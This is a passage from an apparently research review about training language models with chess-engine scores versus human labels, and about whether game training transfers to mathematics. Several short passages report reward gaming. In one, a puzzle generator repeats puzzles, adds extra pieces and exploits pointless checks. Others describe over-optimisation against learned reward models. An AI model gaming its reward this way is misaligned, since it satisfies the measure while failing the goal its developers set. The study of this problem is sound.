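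*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) comes closer to what an engine does by labeling steps in logic problems with Z3, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, and steps in word problems with the proof assistant Isabelle. A 7-billion-parameter language model first translates the word problems into formal statements, so a mistranslation could produce a wrong label even though the proof check is sound.

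*PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to search for documents before they answer, uses labels from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Researchers checked 50 examples and agreed with 84% of its step labels. A second audit, by a stronger model, found good agreement on answers (a kappa of 0.82) and moderate agreement on searches (0.52). Agreement was barely better than chance (0.12) on reasoning steps, where the question was whether a passage added useful new information. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the second audit, but their labels are the closest to those a chess explanation would need.

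According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a learned step checker brings back the opportunities for gaming that programmatic rewards had removed from final answers. The paper instead proposes checking each step against the declared input and output types of the operation it performs. Verifiable process supervision also moves away from learned checkers. However, a type check is more limited than a check against an engine, because a step can have the right types but the wrong content.

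### What $10,000 buys

Suppose a team has $10,000 for labels. As in the earlier labelling budget, engine time costs five cents per core-hour and each score takes a tenth of a second. Each label from sampled continuations needs eight continuations of 250 tokens, generated on a rented GPU that costs $2 an hour and writes 2,000 tokens per second. An expert is paid $30 an hour and spends five minutes on each solution. These prices are assumptions, but the number of steps per solution (10.7) and the share of labels that pass quality control (74%) come from OpenAI's dataset.

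| Label | Number for $10,000 |
|---|---|
| Engine score for a move | 7.2 billion |
| Step label from sampled continuations | 18 million |
| Usable expert step label | About 31,500 |

The human labels cost about 32 cents each, over 200,000 times as much as the engine scores. They would still be far more expensive if the assumed wage were doubled or halved.

But few projects could use seven billion scores. At these prices, scoring every legal move in the 19,200 positions that Hwang and colleagues used would cost less than a dollar, and their 56 GPU-hours of training would cost about $112. A project of that size would still have nearly all of the $10,000 to spend on human labels after paying for the engine.

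Having people score every answer during training would cost too much. At $2.50 per expert label, a run that produced 153,600 answers would cost $384,000 to label. Teams instead have people label a sample of the answers and train a reward model to imitate those labels. The practical alternative to an engine is therefore usually a reward model, which carries the same risk of over-optimisation as any other surrogate.

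Computed labels also have a fixed cost, because a program that checks claims needs a parser and tests against absurd answers. If building these takes an engineer 40 hours at $100 an hour, the same $4,000 would buy about 12,600 expert step labels, more than Uesato and colleagues used. For a small dataset that nobody plans to extend, human labels can be cheaper.

### Noise, bias and coverage

| | Engine scores | Human step labels |
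|---|---|---|
| Labels per answer | One for the move, and more if a program can extract claims | About 11, one per step |
| Noise | Small, and repeatable under fixed settings | Large for subtle faults |
| Main sources of bias | Evaluation errors, and the assumption of strong play | Limited skill, and the wording of the instructions |
| Coverage | Every legal move, but only computable claims | Any claim the labeller understands |
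| What they measure | How good the move or how accurate the claim is | Whatever the instructions ask for |

Uesato and colleagues had to select their annotators carefully. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed a test on four solutions. Four of those 21 later disagreed with the others so often that the researchers dropped their work, about a fifth of the training data. The remaining annotators agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time. That figure is slightly too high because the researchers used the same problems to decide which annotators to remove.

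Agreement was much worse on solutions with the right answer. Two annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether such a solution was sound, but they judged nearly nine in ten of them sound, so they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. The kappa was only 0.34. An engine's score is least useful in these cases, since the move is good and only the reasoning is in doubt.

The labellers' skill also limits human labels. The players who judged commentary for Kim, Goh and colleagues had an average rating of 1776. They could probably recognise a false claim about a pin, but might not always understand why a 2700-rated model ranks one quiet move above another. An engine can compare such moves more accurately than almost anyone a team could hire.

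### What engines do not score

An engine's score depends only on the position and the move, so it is the same for every reader. In the rook ending, "Re8 is mate" and "Black's own pawns shut in the king, so a check from e8 is mate" are both true and support the same move. A beginner learns more from the second explanation, though a strong player may find it tedious.

Checking whether claims are true doesn't measure whether they are useful. A trace could list a dozen true but useless facts and get full credit for accuracy. *VersaPRM* has a separate category for steps that are correct but redundant. A program can count repeated claims, but whether a new claim helps depends on what the reader already knows. In a chess lesson, the most useful comment might be that h3 gives White's king an escape square, even if h3 isn't the best move.

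Originality raises a similar difficulty. A program can measure how much a position differs from those in a database, but it could still rate a random arrangement of pieces as highly original.

People also have to choose the goal, such as whether a model should win games, explain them, or set problems at the right level for a student. An engine's scores can't settle that choice. In the rocket study, the simulator computed the cost and the altitude, but Simonds decided how many dollars a metre was worth.

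Human labels for these qualities are noisy. In the commentary study, the players agreed far less about relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency (a kappa of about 0.2) than about correctness. If two raters' scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $k$ raters has a reliability of

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

If the correlation between individual raters' scores is 0.2, the average of five raters' scores has a reliability of 0.56, and reaching 0.8 takes sixteen raters. A team that wants to reward clarity may have to pay for many ratings of each explanation or write more precise instructions for the raters.

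### Creative puzzles, with people as the judges

In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) used an engine to train a puzzle-generating model for a quality that engines don't score. The model is a 200-million-parameter network trained only on chess positions. It earns a reward of 1 for a puzzle with a single clearly best solution that is also counter-intuitive.

To measure counter-intuitiveness, the researchers started from 84 examples that people had picked, 39 counter-intuitive and 45 not, and searched for the combination of engine statistics that best separated the two groups. The resulting formula depends mostly on how deep Stockfish has to search before it finds the solution, with a small deduction for moves that capture material.

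On 41 other examples, the formula's average precision was 0.74. Ranking every counter-intuitive puzzle above every ordinary one would score 1, and a random order would score a little over 0.5. Feng and colleagues chose the formula partly by its score on those 41 examples, so 0.74 is somewhat too high. Ranking the puzzles by how clearly the best move stood out scored only 0.38.

After reinforcement learning, 2.5% of the generated positions met both conditions, up from 0.22%. Feng and colleagues had to change the reward several times to reach that rate. At first the model produced the same puzzle over and over, and it added extra queens and knights. It also found positions in which the defender can give pointless checks, which make a puzzle harder for an engine without making it more interesting for a person. Feng and colleagues added filters for repetition and limits on the number of pieces.

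Eight strong players then rated forty puzzles, ten from each of four sources, on a scale from 0 to 3. All forty had passed the engine's tests.

| Source | Creative | Fun | Counter-intuitive | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 | 2.74 |
| Generated, final choice by people | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 | 2.59 |
| Generated, chosen by the program | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.28 |
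| Lichess, chosen by the program | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 2.53 |

According to the paper's abstract, experts found the generated puzzles more creative than those in books. This is true only of the puzzles that people had selected, and their lead of 0.09 is well within the spread of the ratings. Their lead in fun is more convincing. The generated puzzles that the program chose still rated higher than those from Lichess on everything except realism, so the engine-based reward was useful. But puzzles that passed the same tests differed by more than a point in fun, and the reward can't explain that difference.

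Three well-known experts also reviewed and praised a booklet of the selected puzzles. Two of them, Amatzia Avni and Jonathan Levitt, had written books that supplied examples for tuning the reward. Their approval is therefore good evidence that the method captured their own taste, but weaker evidence that it captured other people's.

### Known answers as a test of weaker labels

Computed labels can also measure how well a model learns from a worse source. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know what happens when people supervise a model more capable than they are. As a stand-in for the people they used small language models, whose answers became the training labels for larger ones. One of the tasks was to find the first move of Lichess puzzles. The solutions are known, so Burns and colleagues could compare the larger model, the student, with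 its supervisor and with the same model trained on correct solutions. They report

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor solves 30% of puzzles, the student 50%, and the model trained on correct solutions 80%, the student has recovered 40% of the gap.

In chess, student models recovered more than 40% of the performance gap when supervisor and student were close in size, and almost none of it with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share. Training in stages helped, with each model labelling puzzles for a slightly larger one. QUEEN's rounds of self-improvement are similar, except that Stockfish corrected the labels in every round.

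On language-understanding tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. Of the three tasks, weak supervision worked worst on the one closest to judging clarity or helpfulness, where a computed score is least likely to exist.

If the chess result applies to human labellers, paying club players to label moves for a much stronger model would teach it little. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their experiments may differ from training on human labels. Models may find people's errors easier to imitate than a small model's errors, which would make training on human labels harder. The stronger models in the experiments had also seen strong human play in pretraining, which may have made good moves unusually easy to elicit.

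The students also tended to learn their supervisors' mistakes as training went on. In the language tasks, stopping when accuracy on the true answers peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap. Finding that peak requires true answers, so a team with a few hundred computed labels could use them to decide when to stop, even if people had to label everything else.

### Many approximate labels or a few good ones?

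Random errors average out over many labels, but bias doesn't. If a score has a bias of $b$ and a random error of typically $\sigma$, the typical error of an average over $n$ independent labels is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \sigma^2/n}.$$

Suppose people rate the clarity of a model's explanations on a 100-point scale, with no bias and a random error of 20 points per rating. A computed measure of clarity has the same random error and a bias of 10 points. The average of four human ratings has a typical error of 10 points, and no number of computed scores can do better, because averaging doesn't remove their bias. If the bias were only 1 point, it would take 400 human ratings to match the average of a very large set of computed scores.

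For chess moves, engine scores have little bias in most positions and cost almost nothing, so the case for using them is very strong. Programs can also keep labelling a model's latest answers, whereas human labels become less relevant as the model changes. This may be one reason OpenAI's human labels worked less well on Llama's solutions. In Go, Ma and colleagues had 10 million positions scored by KataGo but only 100,000 human commentaries.

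The argument against plentiful computed scores is that they change what a project tries to achieve. A team building a chess tutor can measure move quality every few minutes but explanation quality perhaps once a month, so it will tend to keep whatever improves the moves. Filtering with Stockfish made QUEEN a much stronger player, yet its explanations scored lower for chess concepts than those of weaker players such as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The effort clearly went into move quality, which was easier to score, though this doesn't show that the filtering made the explanations worse.

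A bias of 1 point on ordinary explanations is also a poor guide to the bias on explanations written to score well, because of over-optimisation. A few human labels on the trained model's answers can therefore be more useful than a much larger number collected before training.

### Ways of combining them

In the puzzle project, people supplied the examples that defined the goal, the engine scored the candidates, and people made the final choice. People contributed 125 examples to the tuning, while each generating model produced a million positions for the engine to test.

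A program can also choose what people label. Lightman and colleagues mostly gave their labellers wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly. In their small-scale simulation, this made each label about 2.6 times as useful. In chess, the engine could first discard traces with bad moves or false claims. People could then read the rest for faults the engine can't detect.

People can also correct a computed average by rating a random sample. Suppose a program gives 10,000 explanations an average clarity score of 80, and people rate a random 100 of them an average of 12 points lower than the program does. The corrected average is 68. If the differences between the human and program scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the corrected average is 1.5. If the human ratings themselves have a standard deviation of 25, it would take about 280 of them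 to reach the same precision without the program. This method doesn't correct the reward for any particular explanation.

Audits of computed labels are often too small for such corrections. The 86% accuracy in *Math-Shepherd* was measured on 160 hand-labelled steps, so it has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Kim and colleagues had a person rate 50 traces, which could be enough to show that a judge ranks traces sensibly, but is too few to show reliably how often it makes a particular kind of mistake.

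A team could make the choice as follows:

1. Have people collect about a hundred good and bad examples of what the model should do, and set some aside.
2. List the qualities that separate the good examples from the bad, and mark those that a program can compute from the state.
3. Check whether the computed scores rank the good examples higher. If they don't, leave them out of the reward, however cheap they are.
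4. Use computed scores for the qualities that pass, and spend the human budget on the rest, with several raters per answer where people disagree.
5. During training, have people rate random answers and the highest-scoring ones. Stop if their ratings fall while the reward rises.
6. Judge the finished model on the examples set aside, with raters who had no part in designing the reward.

People have almost nothing left to label after step 2 if the model only has to win games. For a chess tutor, the engine would check the moves and the facts, and nearly all the money would go to people who can tell whether a student understood the explanation. Students could supply some of those labels themselves by solving a similar position afterwards and having an engine score their moves.

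## Whether the training carries over to other tasks

A team building a chess tutor needs its model to be good only at chess. Much of the interest in games, however, comes from the hope that training on them will improve a model's reasoning elsewhere. That hope mixes three claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Replication:** the method works again in a second domain | Reward true claims in chess, then train another model by rewarding correct calculations | A gain over outcome-only training in the second domain |
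| **Skill transfer:** training in one domain improves results in another | Train on a game, then test on mathematics | A larger gain than in a control trained for equally long on ordinary data |
| **Habit transfer:** honest or careful reasoning spreads | Reward true claims in chess, then count false statements in mathematics | Fewer false statements than in a control trained for equally long on chess outcomes alone |

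Kim and colleagues trained a new model on arithmetic for their GSM8K experiment, so it is a replication rather than a test of skill transfer. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that training on simulated mechanics improved performance on olympiad problems, which is skill transfer, though between closely related tasks.

Testing whether skills transfer from games requires a control model trained on ordinary problems, because almost any reinforcement learning can teach a model to finish its answer, put it in the place the grader checks and reason for longer. The control should make those gains too, so only improvement beyond the control's is evidence for games. *GlyphBench* (2026) makes this kind of comparison by training copies of one Qwen3.5-4B model on games, mathematics or code, then testing them all on the same reasoning problems. But the mathematics and code runs each use only 100 fixed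 problems, so games could produce better results simply because they offer more variety.

### Self-play in three small games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a poker game with three cards) and a negotiation game about trading resources. At the end of each game, the winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets −1, while a draw earns 0. No engine scores the moves, although tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker are small enough to solve exactly, so a version with graded rewards would be easy to build.

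The two sides of a game may have unequal chances of winning, so the program keeps a running average of the reward for each side of each game and subtracts it from that side's reward. Without this step, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

Training lasted 400 steps of 128 samples each. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two covering science and general knowledge. For comparison, Liu, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 25,000 winning game records from the larger Qwen3-32B.

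| Starting model | Before | After fine-tuning on games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Chance doesn't explain the largest gain, since three runs starting from Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 44.5 with a spread of about 0.5. On at least two benchmarks, only the base model's prompts included worked examples, so the comparison isn't exact. The examples probably helped the base model, if anything.

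In the most informative control, the same base model trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The model's win rate against that opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its benchmark average ended at 33.4, slightly below where it started. Training by self-play on the same game raised the average to 43.4. So learning to play and to give valid answers was not enough to improve the benchmark average. Liu, Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the opponent in self-play, which keeps improving.

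Training the base model on 12,000 mathematics problems raised its average to 46.0, only 1.5 points above self-play. The paper doesn't report the length of that run, so it isn't quite a proper control for testing skill transfer. The runs that combined both kinds of training are more informative. Games followed by mathematics reached 46.5, and mathematics followed by games reached 48.1. If the two taught separate skills, most of their individual gains (10.5 points for games and 12.0 for mathematics) should have added up, so they seem to improve largely the same thing.

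### Snake and questions with pictures

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and text, on two simple games. In Snake, the model receives a board with two snakes and must name the best move and any moves that lose immediately. In Rotation, it receives views of an object before and after a turn and must decide whether the turn was 90 or 180 degrees. The reward is 1 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the right format. The correct answers come from the rules of Snake or the known rotation.

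After training on both games, the average score on three sets of mathematics questions with pictures rose from 47.7% to 50.6%. Geometry rose from 44.8% to 57.1%, and questions about scenes of three-dimensional objects from 54.9% to 81.7%. Xie and colleagues ran several controls with Snake alone:

| Training on Snake | Mathematics | Geometry | 3D scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 44.8% | 54.9% |
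| Reinforcement learning | 49.4% | 55.0% | 82.6% |
| The same without strategy hints | 48.0% | 50.1% | 80.4% |
| The same with random moves as the "correct" answers | 47.5% | 47.5% | 55.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the same data | 38.0% | 32.1% | 71.5% |

GPT-4o wrote the hints in the training prompts, such as finding the nearest apple by its Manhattan distance (the number of horizontal and vertical steps). Without these hints, training on Snake raised the mathematics score by only 0.3 points. Xie and colleagues say that their model saw no equations or worked solutions during training, but some of the Rotation prompts contain a rotation matrix and short worked examples. The small gain in mathematics may therefore come partly from the hints.

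Xie and colleagues also compare their model with MM-Eureka, which was trained on mathematics from the same starting model. On the mathematics questions the two are almost level, at 50.6% and 50.1%. Their reported lead of 28.7 points in geometry is misleading because it comes entirely from one of the two geometry sets, where MM-Eureka scores 3.8% and the untrained model 45.6%. On the other set, MM-Eureka beats the game-trained model, 53.1% to 51.0%. Training on mathematics is unlikely to have ruined a model's geometry skills on just one test, so MM-Eureka probably gave its answers in a form that the grader rejected.

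### Learning or elicitation?

The main rival explanation is that training on games teaches the model little and instead brings out abilities or answer formats it already had. Researchers call this *elicitation*.

In the SPIRAL results, models without instruction tuning gained more than tuned ones. The three base models gained 8.0 to 10.5 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the DeepSeek model gained 2.0 and 1.4. The DeepSeek model may have had less room to improve, but that probably doesn't explain Llama's small gain, since Llama started at 23.9. Liu, Yu and colleagues report a gain of 1.8 points for another tuned model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, although the eight scores they list show an average gain of 1.0.

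The base model's results also indicate that the training mostly taught it to give usable answers. Qwen3-4B-Base did worse than random moves at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, and its self-play games lasted 1.7 moves on average, so many of them probably ended with an invalid move. At Pig, a dice game it never trained on, it won 0.2% of games against Gemini 2.0 Flash before training and 97.6% after training on tic-tac-toe alone. It could not have learned about dice from tic-tac-toe, and the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the model also won 97.6%.

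Answer format can't explain all of the gains. The model trained against a fixed opponent also learned to make valid moves but didn't improve on the benchmarks. In Snake, training with random labels kept the format reward and the hints but produced almost none of the gain on 3D scenes. These controls rule out the simplest version of elicitation, in which any training with the right format would produce the gains. A reward the model can learn from might still work by making it reason longer with methods it already knew. MM-Eureka scored 79.3% on the 3D scenes after training on mathematics, which suggests that Snake wasn't essential to the gain there.

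A common measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, an untrained model has a 30% chance per attempt of solving each of 60 problems, a 5% chance on each of another 20, and no chance on the rest. Training raises the 30% to 60% but lowers the 5% to zero. With one attempt per problem, the expected score rises from 19% to 36%. With a hundred attempts, the untrained model solves about 80% and the trained model only 60%. Training has made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve but has not enabled it to solve any new ones.

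Xie and colleagues found that their game-trained model did better with few attempts, but the untrained model overtook it as the number of attempts grew. The same happened to MM-Eureka, so the pattern isn't specific to games. The result supports elicitation, the view that training draws out abilities the model already has, but guessing can inflate pass@k. With four options, sixteen random guesses include the right one 99% of the time. The test is more convincing on free-response problems, or when someone also checks the reasoning.

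Other work disputes that reinforcement learning is limited in this way. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a method in which a model varies existing problems and then solves them, which produces gains even at large $k$. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training can enable a model to do things its base version could not. Neither result would settle whether the limit applies to training on games.

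Three further experiments would help to separate learning from elicitation:

- Train a control on a trivial task with the same answer format, such as copying a move from the prompt. Any gain it makes isn't due to the game.
- Start from a model that already reasons at length and formats its answers well.
- Predict in advance which questions a game should help with. Snake helped most with coordinates and Rotation with angles, which looks like the learning of specific skills, but the hints for each game covered the same topics. The comparison needs repeating without them.

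### Chess, Go and search

The 2026 work closest to engine scores is *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which trains models on search results from games, including ranked alternatives and their consequences. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the win rate in unfamiliar games rose from 15% to 45%, and the average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6. The effect varied between models, and the paper's conclusion about transfer is only conditional. The largest reported gain was on the same base model that gained about 10 points from self-play without search, so it may reflect that model's untapped ability more than the value of search.

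Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on chess, then tested it on programming, logic and mathematics. Most scores stayed about the same, but those on the logic benchmark ZebraLogic and on AIME 2025 improved. AIME has only 30 questions, and testing on several benchmarks makes it more likely that some scores will rise by chance.

They also came close to running the control needed to test skill transfer, by replacing part of an ordinary training set with chess while keeping its size the same. One model trained on 10,000 mathematics problems, and another on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 chess examples. A second pair compared an even split of mathematics and code with an even split of mathematics, code and chess. In both pairs, the model trained with chess did better on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but it covers only one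 benchmark, and the greater variety of training data could again be the cause. Training another model with the same share of a different unfamiliar task would show whether chess itself matters.

The Go model LoGos has strong general scores, but Ma and colleagues also trained it on a great deal of mathematics and programming. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 40.0% on AIME, compared with 13.3% for its base model, and 65.7% on KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark, compared with 20.4%. Go's contribution to these gains is unclear without a comparison model trained on the same mixture minus the Go data. The scores show that a model can become strong at Go and keep its other abilities.

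Success at chess puzzles may not even carry over to the rest of chess. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) introduces KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter model that can only solve chess puzzles. It beat recent open chess-trained language models on a large sample of beginner puzzles. A high puzzle score could therefore come from pattern matching, so it is weak evidence that a model will reason better about anything else.

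### What training on games can damage

Supervised fine-tuning is riskier than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on Snake lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores by 9.7 points in mathematics and 12.7 in geometry, and fine-tuning on the SPIRAL game records lowered the averages of both the DeepSeek model and Qwen3-4B-Instruct by about 2 points. Reinforcement learning on the same games avoided these losses. After reinforcement learning on both Snake and Rotation, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 72.2% on general image tests, compared with 72.4% before.

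Outside games, *RL's Razor* (2025) also found that supervised fine-tuning caused much more forgetting than GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, for the same progress on a new task. Across dozens of trained models, those whose output probabilities had moved further from the original model's forgot more. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly. It also found that the shift in output probabilities didn't fully predict forgetting.

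Reinforcement learning can also lower performance on other tasks. Training on Kuhn poker against a fixed Mistral opponent lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's average score from 34.0 to 29.6. Many of the chess projects begin with supervised fine-tuning on engine-based text, so they need to check for drops on other tasks before reinforcement learning starts.

### Do careful habits spread?

None of these experiments tests habit transfer, because they measure only whether final answers are right.

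Liu, Yu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to classify reasoning traces and found case-by-case analysis in 72% of game traces and 71% of mathematics solutions late in training. These figures compare two tasks at the same stage, so they don't show that the games caused the model to reason this way. A model can also work through cases and still get some of them wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model sets out three cases and says it will round each to a power of ten, but then gives 20 minutes and 400,000 years, neither of which is a power of ten. The paper marks all the cases as correct.

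Liu and colleagues observed that their chess-trained model took more steps and checked its work more when solving two logic puzzles. Two examples are too few to show that it usually does this, and it could have copied the style from other models' analyses, which it had earlier been trained to imitate. *Stratagem* (2026) has a language model judge whether reasoning in a game could apply to mathematics or programming. The judgment is based on how abstract the reasoning is, so an abstract but false argument could still pass.

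The closest hint of transfer comes from the GSM8K experiment, where rewarding only agreement between the reasoning and the answer also made the calculations more accurate. That improvement was within the same task and might not extend to other subjects. A chess model, for example, can earn its rewards for correct claims by learning to tell which piece is on e5, without learning to check what it writes in general.

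A direct test would take fairly little work because Kim and colleagues already have pairs of chess models, one trained with claim rewards and one on outcomes alone. Researchers could give both models GSM8K problems, without further training, and count the false calculations and the answers that don't follow from the reasoning. Reliably detecting a difference of 5 percentage points would take about 1,500 independent calculations per model. The test should also include questions with too little information to answer, to see whether either model says so more often.

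A third chess model would make the result easier to interpret. It would train in the same format for the same length of time, but the program would check its claims against a different position. If this model also made fewer arithmetic errors, the cause would be practice at writing detailed claims rather than the reward for making them true.
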